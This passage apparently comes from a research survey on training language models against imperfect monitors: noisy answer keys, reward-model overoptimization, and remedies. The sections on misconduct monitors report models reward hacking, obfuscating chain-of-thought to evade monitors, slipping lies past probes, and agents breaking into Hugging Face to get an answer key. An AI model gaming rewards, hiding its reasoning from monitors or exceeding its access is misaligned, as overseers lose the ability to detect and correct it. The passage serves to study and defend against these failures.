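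Other real monitors wrongly accept some outputs, but the generator doesn't learn to cause these errors. For example, the original MBPP tests pass some wrong programs. In one study, those tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and the wrong acceptances didn't increase over 800 steps.

### Answer keys that share the model's mistakes

Wrong answer keys cause a different kind of systematic error. The same wrong answer earns a reward every time its question comes up, but not on other questions. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and replaced a growing share of the keys with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily, by 1.5 percentage points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 with all of them wrong.

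Earlier work had reported much smaller losses from keys that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that 16.4% of the "wrong" keys were right. In some cases the problem had several correct answers, and in others the program comparing answers had missed that two were equivalent.

During training, the average reward was 149% higher with all-wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys matched mistakes the model already tended to make. After training on the wrong keys, the model solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. A developer watching only the reward would have wrongly concluded that training was going very well.

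The formula for random errors doesn't describe this case. If a key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer to that question, so *b* is 1 and J is −*a*. With all the keys wrong, the formula predicts a collapse, but the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, or slightly worse. This is probably because learning a wrong answer to one problem only partly carries over to others.

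Human mistakes in the training data also damage the trained model. Zhu and Kang corrected the errors in the 600-example sample of database-query tasks mentioned earlier. Five models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals.

This seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues, but *Checking the Checkers* points out that the two studies tested different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem appeared, so the errors partly cancelled out over many updates. A wrong answer key pushes the model in the same direction every time. The survey describes such errors as ones the generator can't trigger, which is true in the sense that no single trick works on every question. But the high rewards show that the generator could still gain reward from them one question at a time.

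The survey doesn't settle why completely random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly vanished on problems from 2025. Qwen may already have seen the older problems, or training may have strengthened habits it already had. In either case, a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the monitor works. This affects much of the literature, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

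### What research on reward models had already shown

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used GPT-3 models to measure the harm done by too much training against an imperfect score. Human labels were too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a generator against the smaller models while tracking the larger model's score.

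The imitation's score kept rising, while the original's rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, the original's score followed the curve

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the start of such a fall. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log *d* in place of the second *d*, which makes the fall more gradual. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

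They also argued that the fall required a kind of error other than independent noise. If the imitation's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would always raise the true score on average. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of the true scores, 80% of the apparent gain would be real. Random errors in a pass-or-fail monitor similarly shrink the gain without reversing it.

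*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so overoptimization occurs in those methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely go with a given amount of data. Their answer is that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

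√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M. The developer can then allow about twice the divergence, but the achievable improvement rises by only about 41%. Letting K grow faster than log M brings no further benefit and risks the fall that Gao and colleagues found. The formula closely fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, whether or not the comparisons contained random inconsistencies. However, a 70-billion-parameter model again took the place of human judgement, so these experiments did not test the formula on people's own preferences.

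### Matching the remedy to the error

The evidence for most remedies covers only one kind of error. *Checking the Checkers* counts just seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

**Gradient correction** adjusts the updates for known error rates. The simplest version subtracts *a* from each reward and divides the result by J. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's scaling would cancel this correction, so developers apply it after the scaling. The method also magnifies chance variation when J is small, because dividing by a J of 0.1, for example, multiplies every difference in reward by ten.

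Another version of the correction needs only *b*, which a developer can estimate by sending about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small model. In a test where the rule wrongly rejected certain formats, this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang found that the correction did not reliably help with keys that shared the model's mistakes, even when they supplied the true error rates. The correction assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, which may explain this result. Neither version has been tested on exploitable errors.

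**A second verifier** can reconsider the answers that a rule rejects. TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, added 2.6 to 2.8 points this way and made each training step 6% longer. Another combination of a rule and a model added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. These tests addressed wrong rejections, and how often TinyV accepts wrong answers is unreported. If the generator learns to produce wrong answers that the second verifier accepts, the rule offers no protection, because the second verifier can overturn its rejections.

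Hardening the judge means training it to reject inputs it previously accepted by mistake. In one study, this reduced the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. But a new search found inputs that the hardened judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. The study tested only one pairing of generator and judge, so a different generator might find these weaknesses during training.

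**Repairing tests and answer keys** removes errors at their source. One audit of MBPP examined 16 sampled programs per problem to find the tests most likely to reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrong acceptances. Since those errors had hardly affected accuracy on new problems, the main benefit may be a more accurate training reward. The case for correcting answer keys is stronger, because correcting them was the only remedy that worked against the errors Zhu and Kang studied.

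**Occasional use of a trusted monitor** helps when running it at every step is impractical. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was mostly enough to delay learning rather than let it plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the generator kept the phrase that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every output, so the useful training signal came from the perfect one.

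### When a more accurate monitor barely helps

Replacing a monitor with a more accurate one can improve the trained model surprisingly little. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the model xVerify recognises correct answers far better than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but using it as the source of rewards instead improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

The formula for random errors suggests one reason. The MATH-500 rule described earlier already has a J of 0.896, so a perfect monitor would raise the true difference in reward by only about 12%, and much of that advantage disappears if training runs long enough. A better monitor matters more if the rule rejects nearly all the correct answers to some questions, because the generator can't learn from those questions.

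A monitor's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to the errors a generator will find during training. One process reward model withstood deliberate attacks in tests but failed once a generator was trained against it. Conversely, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, but training with it produced better generators.

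Large differences in judge accuracy still affect the trained model. In one comparison, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the generator worse than before training, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they replaced the MBPP tests with language-model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Each result came from a single run.

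A developer choosing between two fairly accurate monitors learns more by training a generator against each and scoring the results with a more trusted check than by running another benchmark. The trial has to run long enough to expose the monitor's weaknesses. In one study of a fine-tuned mathematics verifier, the reward and the true score diverged only after about 450 training steps.

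## When training teaches the generator to satisfy the monitor instead of the task

Some monitors look for misconduct, such as cheating on a test or lying to a user, rather than judging answer quality. A developer can reduce the reward whenever such a monitor flags an answer. The generator can then avoid the penalty by stopping the misconduct or by continuing it in a form the monitor misses. In the second case, the developer is worse off than before, because the misconduct continues but the monitor no longer flags it.

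When training uses a monitor to penalize misconduct, the exploitable errors described earlier arise in the same way. In addition, the main reward, for example from a faulty test suite, still reinforces the misconduct, so the generator earns the full reward whenever the monitor misses a case.

### Why developers want to stop reward hacking

Reward hacking can change how a model behaves outside the task where it learned to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents and then trained it in coding environments that the company actually used. Once the model had learned to hack these environments, it scored worse on all six of the researchers' tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage, cooperation with malicious actors and pretending to accept its training.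 Preventing the hacking prevented this wider misalignment, as did more varied safety training and inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the hack in the training prompts.

The evidence that models learn to hack rewards is stronger than the evidence that this makes them more broadly misaligned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the work with open models and found hacking across many models and settings, but serious misalignment on only some of the tests.

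Reward hacking may also have caused harm outside the laboratory. In one incident, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. Wong and colleagues mention reward hacking as one suggested explanation.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that is about to cheat often writes this in its chain of thought, which gives a monitor evidence that the answer alone may not contain. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues call this monitoring effective today but warn that changes in training could undermine it.

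In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, tested using a monitor to penalise a model's reasoning when it revealed a plan to hack the reward. They used the true labels only for evaluation. According to Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. The model could then keep hacking the reward without mentioning it.

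Google has since reported an accidental case, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

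A developer who counted only those words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any production model. At the end of that run, the reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks, so reading it was less reliable but still useful.

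The effect may vary between models, because some can control what they write in their reasoning better than others. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score of any current model on a benchmark of this ability.

Training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor even when the reward does not depend on that reasoning. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalised models in simple tasks for mentioning a form of cheating in their answers. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, although no penalty applied there. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that the reasoning became harder to monitor in two of three tasks when the only reward was for the task itself. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the reasoning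 harder to monitor in all three.

### Three tasks that a small model learns to cheat on

Wong and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of ways to use such monitors. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks they had built, each with a known loophole. In the coding task, the model can replace the test that grades its program. In the medical task, it gets half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the biography task, the reward gives too much weight to detail, so the model can raise its score by inventing facts. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the monitors could judge only the answers.

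Each setting had ten training runs, each with the data in a different order. A coding run counted as a failure if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or if the model's ability to solve problems collapsed. Without a monitor, every run on the standard coding problems failed.

They then added a penalty based on either a probe or a language model judge. The probe had been trained on unrelated data to recognise deception, and the judge, Qwen3 235B, received a general description of reward hacking that did not reveal the loophole. On stored examples from the coding task, the judge was right on 86% and the probe on 76%. Most runs still failed with either penalty. The models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

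The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first relied on mistakes the probe already made. The shift in activations that lowered the probe's score came only after hacking had become common. A developer who tested only the final model would see both effects together and might wrongly conclude that the shift had made the hacking possible.

The judges' accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well they would work. GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, and Qwen3 235B were both right about 85% of the time on the stored examples, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

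### When cheating stops paying

Wong and colleagues also tested artificial monitors, made by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Those with 90% or 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and preserving the model's ability to solve problems. Because their errors were random, the artificial monitors were as accurate at the end of training as at the start.

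The rewards help explain why the 90% version worked. In the coding task, an answer received 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code, and a flag subtracted 3.0. A hack received 3.5 before any penalty. Because the monitor caught 90% of hacks, the average fell to 3.5 − 2.7, or 0.8. At the point when hacking typically emerged, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, for an average of 1.05 + 0.5, or 1.55. False alarms on 10% of honest attempts reduced this to 1.25, so trying to solve the problem still had a higher average reward than hacking.

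The same arithmetic gives a general condition for this task. If *p* is the share of honest attempts that succeed, and *w* is the penalty divided by the reward for passing the tests, honest attempts earn more on average when

*w* × J > 1 − *p*

Here J is again 1 − *a* − *b*, with hacks as the bad outputs. With *p* = 0.35 and *w* = 1, J has to be above 0.65 to remove the incentive to hack. The 90% monitor was above this threshold, with a J of 0.8. On the stored examples, the judge's J was about 0.64 and the probe's about 0.41, so both were too low even before the model began to evade them.

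A penalty half as large would require a J above 1.3, which no monitor can have. This fits the finding that light penalties did nothing to stop the hacking. The model did not need to evade the monitor, because hacking raised its average reward despite the occasional penalty.

The condition may also explain why easier problems help. At the start of training, the model solved about 20% of the standard problems, which would require a J above 0.80, and about 49% of an easier set, which would require a J above only 0.51. On the easier set, 60% of runs without a monitor failed, compared with 100% on the standard set, and hacking began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training hardly changed these results, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

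Average reward doesn't fully explain the results, though. Under the 70% monitor, a hack would get an average reward of 1.40 and an honest attempt 0.65, yet this monitor still matched or beat the real ones. Its mistakes gave the model nothing to learn, which also seems to matter.

### Penalty or screening

A developer can also choose how strongly each verdict affects training. Wong and colleagues compared three ways.

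| Use of the verdict | Effect on an answer | What happened in the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive penalty | Loses reward in proportion to the monitor's score | Suppressed more hacking, but 40% of runs collapsed when the penalty was doubled |
| Thresholded penalty | Loses a fixed amount if the score passes a threshold | Light penalties failed; heavier ones suppressed more hacking but gave more reason to evade |
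| Screening | Drops out of training if the score passes a threshold | With a probe, activations did not shift, but some hacking still got through; no benefit with a judge |

A small example shows how a penalty differs from screening. Suppose that three of eight answers are hacks, the other five are failed honest attempts, and the monitor catches two of the hacks. If the penalty equals the reward for passing, the caught hacks get the same total reward as the failed attempts. The missed hack gets an advantage of +2.65 and every other answer gets −0.38, so the update favours whatever separates the missed hack from the caught ones. Screening removes the caught hacks and leaves six answers. The missed hack still gets an advantage of +2.24, so hacking can still spread, but the update no longer compares missed hacks with caught ones.

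Screening therefore teaches the generator less about the monitor, but it depends on catching nearly every hack. Even with perfect labels, it failed in four of ten runs. An answer was labelled a hack only if it replaced the test and did not solve the problem. Answers that replaced the test but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward, and the habit of replacing the test spread from them. A developer who uses screening should therefore also remove behaviour that leads up to a hack, such as replacing the test.

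Very strong penalties cause a different failure. If the monitor penalises nearly every answer, avoiding the penalty can matter more than solving the problem. In some runs, the model stopped attempting the problems and produced useless answers that the monitor didn't flag. This happened in only 12 of 670 runs (two of them for reasons unrelated to a monitor), but it was common with the heaviest progressive penalty.

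A monitor can also lose its value without any visible hacking. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never began to hack. The probe wrongly flagged about 60% of the answers at first and almost none by the end, but it also became worse at detecting hacking. When the researchers tested it on stored examples, it caught 89% of them before training but only 48% after, so it would have missed about half of the cases if the model had started to hack later.

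### Better designs and where they failed

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, switched to a more capable judge, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties. The table gives the change in the rate of reward hacking on new problems, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor.

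| Task and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with almost no loss of correct answers. The probe was this effective even though its J was only about 0.27. On test examples, it flagged 75% of the answers that wrongly agreed with the patient and 48% of the other answers. Screening still works with so many false alarms because a wrongly flagged answer is only left out.

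The biography probe did much worse. It caught 68% of false biographies in a test before training, but only about 30% of those the model wrote while it was learning to hack. The judge stopped the hacking completely, but the model's factual accuracy did not fully recover. With the judge, a strict fact-checker could confirm 32% of the model's claims, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% for a model trained without the loophole.

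No design in the study stopped reward hacking without some loss of performance. The experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model and loopholes the researchers knew about. A larger model may evade the monitor in subtler ways, and in ordinary training nobody has labels that show what the monitor missed.

### When lie detectors produced honest models

Training against a monitor doesn't always lead to evasion. Cundy and Gleave examined when it does, using a probe as a lie detector. Each of their 65,000 examples gives the model some information, such as a record of a fault in an app, and a user's question about it. One answer tells the truth and the other contradicts the information. They assumed that ordinary labellers prefer the lie unless the detector warns them, so they valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1.

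They trained Llama-3.1-8B on labels based on these values. With GRPO, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. Lying jumped to over 85% of answers once the detector caught less than about three-quarters of lies.

Based on average rewards, the turning point should be much lower. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3*t* on average, which is less than the truth earns once *t* passes one-third. The models kept lying well above that point, probably because they had learned which lies the detector would miss. The detector read only the original model's activations, so the models must have gotten lies past it through their wording.

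Direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, was much safer. Models trained with it lied in less than 25% of answers for realistic detectors, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. The model never receives a reward for its own attempts, so it learns little about which lies succeed. However, such methods usually produce less capable models than reinforcement learning does.

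A KL penalty also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

This advice may not carry over to models that write out their reasoning. In the open reproduction of Anthropic's work, models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described solving the problem honestly. Such a penalty can keep the reasoning close to its original style while the behaviour changes. Cundy and Gleave also point out that developers of reasoning models now use weaker KL penalties. The results they report come from one dataset and a starting model already trained to be honest.

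### Making hidden reasoning readable again

If training has made a model's reasoning less informative, further training can partly reverse the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning helps predict its answer. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

The model writes several pieces of reasoning for one question, each followed by an answer. The reward for each pair is

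reward = [log P(answer after its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer after each piece of reasoning))] / answer length

Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning, and a one-word answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.275), or 1.07. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after each of the four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would add no information about the answer beyond what was in the question.

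A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. To discourage this, the method limits how much the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning can change. It also focuses on the least informative reasoning, so the model can't raise its score just by improving reasoning that was already clear.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately made hard to monitor. One had learned to cheat on Python problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Another had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers without saying so in its reasoning.

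| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Python: share of answers that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Python: share of cheating caught by the monitor | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Python: share of other answers wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service: share of answers that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service: share of these denials caught by the monitor | 39.5% | 93.1% |

On the Python problems, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cases. The share of problems the model really solved rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. When training rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor's catch rate rose only to 3.9%, so length doesn't explain the gain. Without the constraint on answers, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1%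 of the other answers, and the model solved far fewer problems.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* used the same idea to try to prevent the damage, adding this kind of reward during reinforcement learning alongside the rewards for the task and for satisfying the monitor. The reasoning stayed readable, and hacking disappeared or never began in two of the three tasks. In the third, which used the proof language Lean, hacking decreased but did not stop.

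The researchers do not yet know whether restored reasoning stays readable when ordinary training continues, or when a model has a reason to evade the monitor again. A developer can therefore use the method as a repair, but has to retest the model after any later training.

### Train on the monitor or keep it for measurement

Researchers disagree about whether a misconduct monitor should affect training at all. Opponents want to keep the monitor useful for measuring misconduct. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that developers should put as little pressure as possible on written reasoning, because that pressure may teach the model to trick the grader. In the project Hobbhahn describes, reinforcement learning rewarded only the model's actions, although an earlier stage of fine-tuning put some pressure on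 its reasoning.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) argues that a monitor's score can fall while the behaviour continues. Google's accidental penalty is an example, and the company cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The case for training on the monitor is that measurement alone doesn't change the model. In the coding task, every run without a monitor ended in hacking, and a developer who only measured it would still have had a model that cheats. Closing a loophole once someone finds it is the most reliable remedy, but large training projects have many tasks, and nobody finds every loophole. If hacking also makes a model worse in other ways, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found, preventing most of it may be worth some risk that the model learns to evade the monitor. The improved designs in the medical task and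 the honest models that Cundy and Gleave trained show that evasion isn't inevitable.

On the evidence, whether to train against a monitor depends on its type. Penalising written reasoning has the worst record, and it damages a source of evidence that developers use for many other purposes. Monitors that read only the answers are a better choice for training, provided they catch nearly all misconduct. Cundy and Gleave recommend a catch rate above 90%, and Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false alarms to achieve a high catch rate. Probes are safer to use for screening than for penalising the model.

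A developer can train on one monitor and keep another in reserve, which Cundy and Gleave recommend for checking whether the model has adapted to the first. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and a second judge may not be different enough. When Wong and colleagues trained models against Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on the three runs they examined. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34 points.

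A probe that reads another part of the model might do better. In the coding task, training against a probe shifted activations mainly in the layer it read and in a nearby one, while the scores of probes on more distant layers barely changed or rose slightly. But those probes were trained on the same data, so they could still share mistakes that were there from the start.

The developer also needs to keep a set of known hacks and test the reserve monitor on them before and after training. Otherwise, if the number of flags falls, the developer can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or the monitor has become worse at detecting it.

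It also matters how the developer uses the reserve monitor's results. A 400-step run in the coding task produces 102,400 answers, each of which can teach the generator something about the training monitor. If the reserve monitor only decides whether to accept the finished model, it gives one verdict per run. Suppose that 20% of runs produce a model that cheats undetected by the training monitor, and that the reserve monitor catches 80% of these and passes every honest model. About 5% of accepted models would then cheat, however many runs the developer had to repeat, provided the runs are independent. If the developer instead keeps adjusting the training until the reserve monitor flags nothing, the reserve monitor gradually becomes another training monitor, and the developer needs a new one in reserve.

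## Checking the monitor with second-level validators and panels

A monitor trained by reinforcement learning, like a generator, can earn reward without doing its task properly. One safeguard is a meta-validator, which assesses the monitor's assessments. Another is a panel of monitors that vote. Both reduce some errors, but neither can remove an error that all the models share, so the system also needs a check that doesn't depend on these models.

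### A reward that ignored the reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs, which an answer key can't grade. They needed a monitor that reads a proof, describes its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs that a model had written for contest problems, and the monitor learned to match their scores:

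reward = format × (1 − |monitor's score − expert's score|)

Format is 1 if the monitor's reply contains the required parts and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward does not depend on the faults that the monitor describes. Suppose the expert gave a score of 0.5 to a proof that divides by a number that could be zero. A monitor that also gave 0.5 but objected to a valid step elsewhere would earn the full reward, even though its criticism would mislead a generator that used it to repair the proof.

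Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the monitor's analyses as well. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it describes are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if they are all real, the wording is accurate and the score fits them. The researchers trained a meta-validator to predict these ratings, and added its rating to the monitor's reward:

reward = format × score × meta

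Here "score" is the term in brackets from the first formula, and "meta" is the meta-validator's rating. In the example, describing only the imaginary fault now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, describing both faults earns 0.5, and describing only the real one earns 1.

The meta-validator's instructions tell it to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. This keeps its task simple, because checking whether a reported error is real takes less work than searching a whole proof for errors. But it also means that the meta-validator can reduce wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances. When expert scores are available, the score term discourages wrong acceptances, since a monitor that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns no reward. Without expert scores, something else has to catch the faults that the monitor misses.

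### Labelling new proofs automatically

The monitor needs new labelled proofs as the generator improves, because the generator's mistakes become harder to spot. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the monitor many times on each proof. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-validator assesses that analysis several times, and it counts as confirmed only if most of the assessments agree with it. If enough of the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

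The two kinds of repetition work well together. Suppose, for example, that one check finds the fault in 30% of flawed proofs and invents a fault in 5% of sound ones. If eight checks err independently, at least one finds the fault in 94% of flawed proofs, but at least one also invents a fault in 34% of sound proofs. Suppose also that the meta-validator assesses each reported fault five times, and that each assessment confirms 90% of real faults and 20% of invented ones. A majority will then confirm 99% of real faults but only 6% of invented ones. If one confirmed analysis is enough to mark a proof down, the procedure still catches 94% of flawed proofs and wrongly marks down only about 2% of sound ones.

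In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure. The procedure fails when the monitor misses a fault in a proof every time. It gives the proof a label of 1, and the monitor is then trained on it as an example of a perfect proof.

The generator's reward also includes a rating of its honesty about its own work. When Shao and colleagues first asked it to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the monitor easily found flaws. They then gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. A generator that writes a proof that scores 0 but accurately describes its flaws receives 0.24, while one that calls the same proof correct receives nothing.

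### What the experts graded

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

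These grades are good evidence that the whole system works, because they come from people rather than from the models that did the training. They don't show how much the meta-validator contributed, since Shao and colleagues report no comparable generator trained without it.

The direct evidence for the meta-validator is weaker. On proofs kept out of training, the average quality rating of the monitor's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-validator gave those ratings. Since training rewarded the monitor for raising them, they would probably have risen even if the monitor had only learned to write analyses that the meta-validator rates highly. Experts could check whether the analyses improved by rating a sample from before and after training. The monitor's accuracy at predicting experts' scores for proofs stayed the same, so any improvement was in the reasons it gave, not in its scores.

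### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Unsupported reasons are common in other monitors too. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written, university-level proofs and had experts mark the errors in each. Language models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts, and a meta-validator compared each explanation with the experts' notes.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
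|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave reasons that did not match the experts' well enough for about a quarter of its correct rejections. A developer who measured only *a* and *b* would count these as successes. That is reasonable if the monitor only blocks answers, but the last column matters more if the monitor's criticism goes back to the generator.

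This meta-validator agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. Unlike DeepSeek's, it was given the experts' notes on the same proof, which made its task easier. Because it relies on those notes, it can grade monitors on a fixed test or help to train them, but it can't check an analysis of a new proof.

Kong and colleagues also used it to train a monitor from an open model. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the monitor rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs and accepted 65.5% of valid ones. When the reward also depended on the reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted 66.1%. Unlike the DeepSeek result, this suggests that training on reasons can improve verdicts, but the test had only 94 proofs, too few to establish a difference of five percentage points.

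Their final system runs the monitor eight times and accepts a proof only if every run accepts it. This lowered *a* from 23.0% to 15.0% and raised *b* from 18.6% to 20.6%, so J rose from 0.58 to 0.64. If the eight runs had erred independently, the system would have accepted almost no flawed proofs and rejected 81% of valid ones. The actual changes were much smaller because the runs mostly gave the same verdict on the same proof.

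In this system, one objection is enough to reject a proof, and nothing checks whether the objection is justified, so an overly strict monitor could cause many valid proofs to be rejected. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the benchmark, and in 94 of those cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error. DeepSeek's procedure guards against this by requiring the meta-validator to confirm an objection. No study has compared the two rules on the same proofs.

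Two earlier designs used a second level for other kinds of answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) had one model write answers, judge them, and then judge which of its own judgements were better. The model trained on these comparisons to improve both its answers and its judging. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) has the reward model DeepSeek-GRM write several judgements of the same answers, then uses a "meta reward model" to choose which ones count in the vote. The meta reward model learned from examples with known verdicts, outside information that Wu's model did not get during its training loop.

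### Why panels disappoint

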